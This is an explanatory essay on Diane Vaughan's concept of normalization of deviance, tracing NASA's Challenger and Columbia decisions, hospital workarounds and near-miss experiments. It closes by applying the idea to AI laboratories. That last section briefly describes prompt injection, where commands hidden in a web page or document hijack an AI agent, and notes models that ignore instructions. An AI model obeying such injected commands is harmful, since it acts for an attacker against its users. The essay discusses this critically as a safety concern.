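# Normalization of deviance, from the Challenger disaster to the safety culture of AI laboratories

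## How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings, and the concept Vaughan drew from it

Normalization of deviance is a process in which an organization repeatedly reclassifies an unexpected sign of danger as acceptable, until its standard of safety has moved without anyone inside noticing. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Other writers have since applied the term to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, to hospitals and other industries, and, since 2025, to the companies that build AI systems. Vaughan's meaning is narrower than the loose one people often give the term, which covers any bad habit that an organization tolerates.

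### The joint and the review

Each shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments under the management of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Workers connected the segments at the launch site, and two rubber O-rings in each connection, called a field joint, kept the burning gas inside. The primary ring was meant to seal the joint and the secondary ring to back it up, with a layer of putty shielding both from the heat. A similar pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Hot gas could eat away part of a ring (erosion) or get past a ring that had not yet sealed (blow-by).

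According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. This was the original standard for acceptable performance, before anyone made an exception. Under that standard, any erosion was an anomaly, meaning behaviour that the design did not predict or allow.

Before every launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review that moved up through four levels. Contractors certified their hardware in writing at Level IV. Project managers examined it at Level III, with managers at Marshall responsible for the boosters. The shuttle program manager in Houston examined it at Level II, and headquarters did so at Level I.

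### From a failed prediction to an accepted risk

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The company had predicted that pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch. In a firing motor, this "joint rotation" loosened the grip on the rings just after ignition. Thiokol's engineers doubted that it would cause significant trouble and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at Marshall disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that making "no change" to the design was "unacceptable", and he drafted two further memos objecting to it, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either. NASA kept the joint but used larger rings and thicker shims to tighten it.

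The first eroded O-ring came from the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had cut 0.053 inch into a primary ring 0.280 inch thick, the deepest erosion found in any recovered field joint. Nobody raised it at the Level I review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in the problem-tracking system.

After new tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that Ray had been right about the backup. Once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, the secondary ring might no longer seal. On 17 December they moved the joint from "Criticality 1R", where the R stood for redundant, to "Criticality 1", the class for parts whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Program rules required redundancy in such a system, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Even so, Glynn Lunney, who handled the waiver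 as program manager, told the investigators he had assumed that the backup would work most of the time, except when the parts happened to fit together badly.

Damage then became common, partly because of NASA's own leak test. To check that the rings sealed, technicians blew air into the space between them. The air could punch holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas later reached the primary ring through those holes. In the first nine flights, when the test pressure was 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, one field joint showed an anomaly. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds at the start of 1984, more than half of the missions had one. Engineers at both organizations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because it gave better proof that a ring was sealing.

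### The five-step cycle

In *Theorizing disaster*, an essay on how she built her explanation, Vaughan (2004) describes finding a sequence of decisions that NASA repeated from launch to launch. The sequence had five steps: a danger signal, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. The review documents that the Presidential Commission assembled show two instances of this sequence, a year apart.

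| Step | STS 41-C | STS 51-D (planned as 51-E) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger signal | Gas erodes primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint on flight 41-B, February 1984 | Soot passes primary rings in two field joints on flight 51-C, January 1985, and heat reaches a secondary ring for the first time |
| Acknowledgement | Thiokol files a problem report and Marshall opens a tracking record | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, orders a recap of all past erosion and blow-by |
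| Review | Thiokol calculates that erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inch; in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion still seals | Thiokol reports that cold made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but finds the damage consistent with earlier erosion |
| Acceptance | Level I approves the flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" | Level I accepts the risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy", with a reference to the 41-C review |
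| Launch | 6 April 1984; a nozzle ring erodes | 12 April 1985; nozzle rings erode |

The original standard permitted no erosion. The reviewers of 41-C instead asked whether erosion would stay below a limit that Thiokol had calculated after studying the damage of 1981. By that measure, the safety margin, the distance between the conditions a system operates under and those in which it fails, had shrunk to 0.005 inch, and it started from a ring that was already damaged. A year later, the reviewers of 51-D did not have to repeat the argument because they could cite 41-C.

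Thiokol's analysis filled eighteen pages at Marshall but had been cut to one chart by the time it reached Level I. The chart did not mention temperature, although 51-C had been the coldest launch to date, with its O-rings at 53°F. It also relied on the joint's redundancy, which NASA had officially removed from the joint's classification more than two years earlier.

### The constraint that did not stop a launch

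A worse signal came in June 1985, when Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint that had flown on mission 51-B in April and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inch of it, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary ring, which held. Safety researchers would call this a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck.

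Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to need resolving or justifying before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, asked him why he trusted the erosion model for the field joints when it had failed for the nozzle. Mulloy answered that an earlier leak check, at 100 pounds, had let the putty hide a bad seal, and that a check at 200 pounds would expose one. But the leak check itself made holes in the putty, and he was relying on a higher-pressure version of it.

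Work on a real fix continued slowly. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, opened a report on the company's seal task force that October with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in the tracking system, though nobody had solved it. The Thiokol engineer who drafted the request told investigators he did so "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy testified that he rejected the closure, but Marshall's staff entered it on 23 January 1986, and the constraint did not come up as an open item in the readiness reviews for Challenger.

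### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. This worried them because of bench tests from the previous year, in which an O-ring was squeezed and then released. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

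That evening they presented their case by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line but took thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing for a delay until, as Boisjoly testified to the Presidential Commission, he could not get anybody to listen. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching.

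Lund explained afterwards that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that a motor was ready, but that night its people tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the call. The officials at Levels I and II who approved the launch never heard about the objection.

The engineers proposed a threshold of 53°F because it was the temperature of 51-C, the coldest flight so far and the one with the worst blow-by in any field joint. Even the people who wanted to stop the launch took a flight NASA had already accepted as their standard. This made their case easier to attack, since someone on the call could point out that a flight at 75°F had also shown blow-by. The managers looked only at the flights with damage, which were scattered across the temperature range. Including the undamaged flights would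 have given them a better comparison. When the investigators did so, they counted damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of twenty at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

### What Vaughan concluded

Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and the Commission's account of managers who broke rules under schedule pressure seemed to describe one. She tested it by checking the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, Vaughan reports, she found that all three complied with the rules. A waiver at NASA was a signed document that permitted an exception after an extra review and an engineering assessment. The physicist Richard Feynman had been shocked to read the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but it also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts, because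 NASA required engineers to state whether the remaining dangers were acceptable. Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 onwards, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

Vaughan found that the people involved were conforming, which is the part of the concept that later users most often miss. "Deviance" describes how their conduct looked to outsiders, or to the participants themselves after the disaster. At the time, the participants saw a known problem that they had analysed and put through the proper channels. A nurse who knowingly skips a required check because everyone does is therefore not yet an example of what Vaughan described, because at NASA the deviation had become the procedure.

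Vaughan names three conditions that together kept the process going. One is the production of culture, her term for the beliefs that a work group builds up through its own decisions. Once the booster engineers had accepted a given amount of erosion and the shuttle had flown successfully, that amount became a precedent, and they based the next decision on it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared many of the charts that justified earlier launches.

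Vaughan calls the wider setting the culture of production. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget at the outset and made efficiency the measure of its success, and NASA sped up its launch schedule to keep its funding. Pressure from schedule, budget or competition to keep launching is called production pressure. In Vaughan's account, engineers learn in training and in their first jobs to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety, so the compromises looked like ordinary engineering, and the pressure rarely took the form of an order to ignore danger. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

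The remaining condition, structural secrecy, arises when division of labour and reporting lines keep decision-makers from understanding what a danger sign means, even though no one is hiding it. The signals reached people mixed with good news, looked like one-off events, or came so often that they became routine. Day-long arguments at the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Outside safety panels learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. By the end of 1985, Ebeling believed that Thiokol should ship no more motors. When the Presidential Commission asked whether he had voiced this, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

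The claim that everyone followed the rules is only partly true. It holds well for the waivers themselves, but NASA's problem-reporting requirements obliged Marshall to take launch constraints to Level II, and the Presidential Commission found that Level II apparently never knew of this one. Marshall's own definition also said that a constraint stood until someone had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy's rationale was weaker: he argued that the damage would stay within past experience. Vaughan's reading of the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's July 1985 memo as a bureaucratic category is also questionable. The word was such a category, but no form required Boisjoly to write, as he also did, of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

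### Amoral calculation, and two objections

Vaughan rejected the explanation known as amoral calculation, in which decision-makers know of the danger and accept it for gain or to stay on schedule. Her explanation also allows for production pressure, but it differs on what people believed when they decided. If managers had been calculating, we would expect the engineers, who answered for safety, to have resisted all along, and the managers to have acted against advice they understood to be sound. Vaughan found instead that engineers and managers agreed, flight after flight, that the boosters were safe enough to fly. Punishing or replacing managers should deter calculation, but she argued that under normalization, new people in the same jobs would face the same pressures and make the same mistake.

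Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy that night, rejected this reading. He had given a plain warning and watched others override it, so he had little reason to believe that nobody recognized the danger. While his colleagues conferred off the line, he told Mulloy that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F at best and that a launch outside that range violated NASA's criteria. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald testified to the Presidential Commission that he called this "asinine", because so large a mass of propellant would barely cool in hours of extreme cold. He added that he would not want to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the investigators to the teleconference, which NASA had not disclosed to them. He wrote a memoir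 with the historian James Hansen, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009).

Vaughan's evidence answers part of this. NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint, so the dispute was over how to interpret a rule, and Marshall's managers interpreted it in the way that seemed natural after years of accepting O-ring damage. The warning was also not equally clear to everyone. Just before the break, McDonald had asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal, and Hardy took the remark as support for launching. Vaughan found that people at each of the three sites hadn't pieced together what happened at the other two until they read her draft. None of this explains the silence towards the investigators afterwards, which looks more like concealment than habit.

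Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, a study of disasters in complex technologies, objected that Vaughan had emphasized culture when she should have emphasized power. On this view, the decisive fact about 27 January is that a customer pressured a contractor and managers overruled their engineers. The Presidential Commission had similarly found that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly made a related complaint about Vaughan's manuscript, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

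Vaughan's reply, in effect, is that power worked through what people took for granted. Congress and the White House set the budget, and the engineers accepted the chain of command as part of their job. Boisjoly testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. Another engineer said that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure". That is a fair description of obedience, but it does not show that culture mattered more than rank on the night of the decision, when engineers had stated the danger and four managers decided. Perrow's objection is weaker for 1984 and 1985, when engineers who wanted a better joint also agreed that the existing one was safe to fly.

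## What Columbia, hospitals and near-miss experiments show about the concept

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost another shuttle to a fault it had known about since the first shuttle flight. On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied Vaughan's term to the way NASA had come to treat the foam in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of its report that examines NASA as an organization.

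### Foam loss before Columbia's last flight

The original standard for foam debris was as strict as the one for the O-rings. The shuttle's specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, and designers built the heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts, below 0.006 foot-pounds. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 damaged heat-shield tiles. Investigators found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which they had pictures, and shuttles came home with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. NASA had budgeted from the start for replacing tiles, so its staff came to see foam damage as one more repair job between flights.

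Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the tank joins the shuttle. The ramp shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to tell, or about one in ten. For most of this period NASA logged each loss it noticed as an In-Flight Anomaly, a status that required someone to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch.

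| Launch | Foam lost from the left ramp area | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Logs an anomaly and closes it after repairing the tiles, without addressing the cause |
| January 1990 | A patch up to 28 inches across, reaching into the ramp | Logs an anomaly, makes small vent holes in nearby foam and closes it |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Logs two anomalies; one office closes its own as an "accepted flight risk", the other as not a safety issue |
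| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Does not notice until the 2003 investigation |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Does not notice until the 2003 investigation |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Logs no anomaly and assigns an "action" instead |
| January 2003 | About 22 inches long, by an estimate during the flight | Treats the strike on Columbia's wing as a maintenance matter |

The foam lost in October 2002 hit one of the boosters and left a gouge three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an anomaly. Program managers declined and gave the tank project a deadline to find the cause. That deadline later slipped until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

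On 31 October the tank project's manager told the readiness review for the next flight that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue and, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of the ramp keeping its foam at 99 percent, using a calculation that left out three known losses and treated the right-hand ramp, which had never shed foam, as equally likely to fail. The reviewers insisted on the label "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and then approved the launch.

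Managers had reasons to hurry. The next shuttle was due to collect a space station crew approaching its 180-day limit in orbit. NASA had also staked its credibility with Congress and the White House on launching a station module called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in under sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The documents for Columbia's own readiness review did not discuss the October strike, because program rules required them to discuss anomalies but not actions.

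### The requests for pictures of the wing

Analysts found the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera showed the damage. Bob Page, who chaired the photo group, immediately asked a manager at Kennedy to get military pictures of the wing in orbit. On 21 January a contractor's manager, Bob White, called NASA's head of shuttle integration in Houston with a similar request. The same day Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, wrote to his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

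The requests from Page and White led managers to contact the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They knew of none, and she did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request on the morning of 22 January, within 90 minutes of making it. Rocha's team took this as a refusal of its own request.

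His team learned that it had to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. It could not do so without knowing how bad the damage was, and it needed the pictures to find that out. Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The team fell back on a computer model meant for much smaller debris. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed the model usually overestimated damage. They reported that the flight was not in danger.

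Ham had also said that little could be done about any damage. NASA later studied this for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and concluded that an early inspection would have left time for a rescue. If astronauts had found the hole on the fifth day, workers could have readied the shuttle Atlantis by 10 February without skipping necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have kept the cabin air breathable until 15 February.

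Engineers had to prove danger, as on the night before Challenger, when the usual rule was to prove safety. Other parts of the record fit Vaughan's account less well. On 21 January Ham reread the argument for flying after the October strike. She had heard it at the review without questioning it, but now she wrote to her superior, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The next day she asked whether foam was too light to ever endanger a shuttle, and the head of integration answered "NO", explaining how an impact could destroy one. So the managers knew that foam could be fatal.

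Columbia's managers believed the foam strike had done no serious harm, relying on an engineer who knew the tiles but was not an expert on the carbon panels of the wing's edge. They were mistaken rather than amorally calculating, although they did very little to check their belief. They also departed from procedure, which Vaughan found the booster managers had followed. Program rules required Ham's team to meet every day, but it met five times in sixteen days.

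### Vaughan's part in the inquiry, and the board's remedy

The report's eighth chapter, "History as Cause", compares Columbia with Challenger and argues that the foam decisions built up precedents in the same way as the O-ring decisions had. Vaughan largely wrote this chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, so Columbia is a second case that fits her theory but not an independent test of it. The chapter also notes that investigators found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers had left about the O-rings. If anything, this suggests that NASA had normalized the foam problem more thoroughly.

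After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created the office but left safety staff at each centre reporting to that centre's director, and later cut their numbers to save money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. In October 2002, the managers who decided that foam loss was not an anomaly also had a launch date to meet. Under the board's proposal, the independent authority would have made that decision instead.

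### How much a run of safe flights proves

At the October 2002 review, the tank project argued mainly that foam had not yet caused serious damage in 112 flights. Reviewers before Challenger had reasoned similarly. A short calculation shows that such a record is weak evidence of safety.

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figure and management the lower one. If every flight carries the same independent probability of loss, *p*, the probability of *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Challenger's last launch followed 24 flights without a loss:

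- At 1 in 100, the probability of that record is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%.
- At 1 in 100,000, it is 0.99999²⁴, or about 99.98%.

The record is therefore only 1.27 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers'. Someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should have shifted only slightly, to 56% for management's and 44% for the engineers'. Even much worse odds were compatible with the record. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁴ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 12%, so at the 95% level 24 safe flights could not rule out a loss on one flight in nine. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was much stronger evidence, and made the whole record nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under management's.

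The 87 safe flights between the two accidents were better evidence, but were still compatible with a risk of up to about 3.4% per flight. To judge the danger from foam, the tank project needed to know how often a shuttle survives when the ramp sheds foam, rather than count all 112 flights. Investigators know of six such losses before Columbia's last launch. All six were harmless, which is compatible with a chance of disaster of up to about 39% per loss. The project's slide mentioned only three such flights, which would put the limit at 63%.

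These figures are calculated as if all flights were identical, which they were not, and they leave out everything an engineer could learn from the damage itself. As Feynman objected in a passage that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted, O-ring erosion was a clue that something was wrong, not a basis for inferring safety.

NASA also had a better method than counting flights. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the risk from the tiles by multiplying the probabilities of each step in a chain of events: a tile comes loose, its neighbours follow, heat burns through, and a critical system fails. They estimated that tile failure would destroy about one shuttle in 1,000 flights, with debris accounting for about 40% of that risk. NASA praised the work but, in the board's view, never made full use of it. The study covered the tiles but not the carbon panels on the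 edge of the wing.

### Near misses in the laboratory

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the outcome differed. The mission went well in one version, and the spacecraft was lost in another. In the third, a design flaw caused a problem that would have been fatal without a chance alignment with the sun. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the loss.

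In another task, participants controlled a rover on Mars and chose whether to drive through a forecast dust storm or wait. Everyone received the same estimate of the danger, but some also learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed. Those participants drove on more often. They did not dispute the stated odds, but the odds felt less dangerous to them. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who heard that a hurricane had spared a house became less willing to protect themselves, but that stressing how nearly the house had been hit could remove or reverse this effect.

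The experiments isolate one part of normalization and show it in people who work in the space industry, but they do not test the rest of Vaughan's process. Each participant judged a short story alone, with no written standard to reinterpret, no earlier decision of their own to defend, and no superiors who would see only a one-page summary.

An organization can also forget a near miss that frightened everyone at the time. In December 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis at a spot where there happened to be a thick aluminium plate underneath. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the day after launch. Fourteen years later, when debris struck Columbia, managers declined to order a similar inspection.

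There is some evidence from records as well as from the laboratory. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, describe how Dillon, Tinsley and two co-authors charted the anomalies NASA reported on each shuttle mission. The number of reports fell over time before both accidents, and the researchers inferred that staff had stopped reporting what they were used to seeing. The inference is plausible, but reports would also have fallen if engineers were fixing the shuttles' faults.

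### How the meaning changed in medicine

The term spread furthest in health care, where its meaning also changed most. In *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (2010), John Banja, a medical ethicist at Emory University, set out to explain how serious violations of accepted practice can persist in hospitals for years. He collected the justifications that clinicians give. They consider a rule stupid or inefficient, break it for the good of the patient, or think it is meant for less trustworthy colleagues. Some never learned the rule properly, or find that new technology has disrupted the routine it belonged to. Colleagues who notice violations are afraid to speak up, and managers soften bad news as they pass it on.

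Researchers have explained normalization of deviance more often than they have measured how common it is. *Banja: Shortcuts and normalization of deviance* (2010), a trade newsletter article, cites a study in which about 17% of anaesthesiologists disconnected blood-pressure or heart monitors before the patient had woken up.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues studied a safeguard that requires nurses to scan the patient's wristband and the drug so that a computer can check that they match. They watched nurses in several hospitals, interviewed staff and examined computer logs. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted. The researchers also described 15 kinds of workaround, such as sticking copies of a patient's barcode to a cart or a doorframe, and 31 causes, including torn wristbands, dead batteries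 and drugs that arrived without a barcode.

These nurses knowingly bypassed the rule, often because following it would have delayed a patient's medicine, whereas the booster engineers had followed theirs. A hospital can try to enforce its rule, or repair the scanners so that people can follow it. Stricter enforcement would not have saved Challenger, because by 1986 the approved procedure already allowed for eroded O-rings. Koppel's figures come from a single period, so they show that departures from the rule were common, but not that any hospital had changed what it considered acceptable.

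Some medical cases are closer to Vaughan's. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, one participant recalled a clinician from elsewhere who found the local process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose. The clinician said that after a while people there just accept that this is how the policy works. In this case the looser standard was official policy, and only a newcomer could see that it was loose.

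Most later writers do not separate the two situations. Sedlar and colleagues define normalization of deviance as a gradual loss of sensitivity to risk among people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures without bad consequences. This definition fits the nurse with the barcode on the doorframe better than it fits the booster engineers.

### How well supported the wider concept is

Two related theories are easily confused with Vaughan's. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are so complex and tightly linked that small failures will sooner or later combine in ways nobody could foresee. Such an accident can happen without a history of accepted warnings, whereas NASA had accepted warning signs from the O-rings and the foam for years. In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker described organizations that move towards disaster through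 many small adaptations to scarce resources and competition, each sensible at the time. His idea is broader than Vaughan's, because an organization can drift without ever finding a distinct anomaly, reviewing it and declaring it acceptable.

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for research on normalization of deviance in dangerous industries and kept 33 of 147 works. They found the same themes across oil, rail, aviation and medicine, among them production pressure, leadership, and a lack of bad consequences. But 13 of the 33 are conceptual articles, which apply the idea without gathering new data. Most of the others start from accidents, incident reports or malpractice claims. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, arguing that the usual tools do not suit conceptual papers and case studies. They call their model preliminary.

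A few of the studies looked at ordinary work, and these are more useful. Interviews with pilots suggested that experienced pilots get used to bad weather and take more risks in it than novices do. Observations of and interviews with Australian train drivers suggested that the drivers had, over time, changed how they interpreted signals in order to keep trains moving. These studies show that standards can shift while nothing is going wrong, but they don't show how often such shifts lead to a crash.

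Studies that begin with a disaster cannot show this either. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, calls it a seemingly universal truth that people find early warning signals after major accidents. People would find such signals even if drift were almost always harmless. Suppose a thousand hospitals let some standard slip and one of them has a catastrophe. Investigators will find the slipped standard and may well name it as the cause, but nobody will investigate the other 999 hospitals. To estimate the danger, researchers would have to pick organizations before the outcome was known, then compare accident rates between those that relaxed a standard and those that did not. None of the 33 works in the review is listed as a study of this kind.

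In the years when NASA was flying shuttles despite foam loss, it also found damaged wiring and cracks in the metal balls inside some of the shuttle's support rods. It stopped launching for these problems, sometimes for months, under the same budget and much the same schedule pressure. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA treated these faults differently because engineers could see clearly how they would destroy a shuttle. Foam had come off repeatedly, and the shuttle had landed safely each time.

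## Do AI laboratories treat warning signs as normal?

Since late 2025, several writers have argued that AI companies are repeating NASA's mistake by carrying on when their systems do things nobody intended and little harm follows. Much of the argument concerns AI agents, language models that can act on their own over many steps, for example by running code or sending e-mails. Some of the best evidence comes from pre-release evaluations, the tests a developer runs to find out what a new model can do and which safeguards it needs.

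### Trust in unreliable output

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He uses it to describe a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. A model may ignore its instructions or lose track of the context, and an attacker can hide commands in a web page or document that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Rehberger therefore wants ordinary software to check a model's output before anything acts on it. He argues that companies increasingly skip such checks because "it worked last time", and that shortcuts they meant to be temporary become the new baseline.

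Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, discussed the post that month in a note with the same title. He had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before a headline-grabbing attack caused real economic harm.

Concluding that AI agents are safe because they have not been attacked is like concluding that the shuttle's O-rings were safe because earlier flights had succeeded. The evidence is even weaker for agents, because attackers can wait until the agents control something worth stealing.

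Rehberger's examples only partly fit Vaughan's process. His rule about checking output is a principle of good security, but he does not show that any company had adopted it for agents and then started making exceptions. He also points out that companies sell agents with a warning that they could let an attacker into the customer's computer. These companies know about the danger and sell the product anyway, which is closer to amoral calculation than to a standard that slipped unnoticed. Rehberger leaves both possibilities open, writing that developers are either unaware of the problem or "simply accepting the deviance".

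### The argument about the developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the concept to the companies themselves. They compare Challenger with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition puts AI developers under production pressure.
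2. Developers take past success as evidence that their systems are safe.
3. Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who decide.
4. Independent oversight is too weak to correct them.
5. Organizations with these features drifted into disaster before, so AI developers are predisposed to do the same, even if they complete every safety process they have.

Barkett and colleagues credit the four mechanisms to Vaughan and Dekker, but the list differs from Vaughan's three conditions. Structural secrecy is hers. Production pressure resembles her culture of production, although she stressed compromises that engineers had learned to see as ordinary, while Barkett and colleagues stress incentives. Weakened oversight is not among her conditions, and false assurance from past success replaces her production of culture, the building up of precedents. This replacement is a loss, because people can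 feel falsely assured without reviewing anything, and Vaughan learned what NASA's staff believed from its record of reviews. Without a similar record, an outsider will struggle to tell whether a company's standard has shifted or the company is knowingly taking a gamble.

Few people would dispute that the leading developers are racing one another, or that governments treat AI as a contest between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has shifted to those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. Their support is thin, because three of the four works they cite date from 2018 or earlier. Production pressure would also fit amoral calculation as well as it fits normalization of deviance.

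According to Barkett and colleagues, developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, and each such release makes stricter standards harder to argue for. But an evaluation can be better evidence than a shuttle flight, because testers can deliberately look for failures, though Barkett and colleagues point out that it may miss behaviour nobody designed it to detect. Earlier releases are weaker evidence than earlier shuttle flights, because successive flights used much the same design, while a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

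Structural secrecy occurs when warnings never arrive or nobody understands them. The main evidence of it at AI laboratories is that safety researchers have resigned in public, complaining that their companies put products first. These resignations could equally be evidence against it, because a researcher who argues with management, loses and leaves has delivered the warning. A reorganization at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is more relevant. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI closed the team that judged whether its models posed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in other teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, which could make it harder to spot a danger that involves both.

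AI developers write, run and enforce most of the tests and policies that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. The description is fair, but their word for it, "erosion", implies that stronger oversight once existed. That was true in aviation, where the regulator had independence to lose, but AI developers have never had a comparable regulator, and Barkett and colleagues call AI governance "embryonic".

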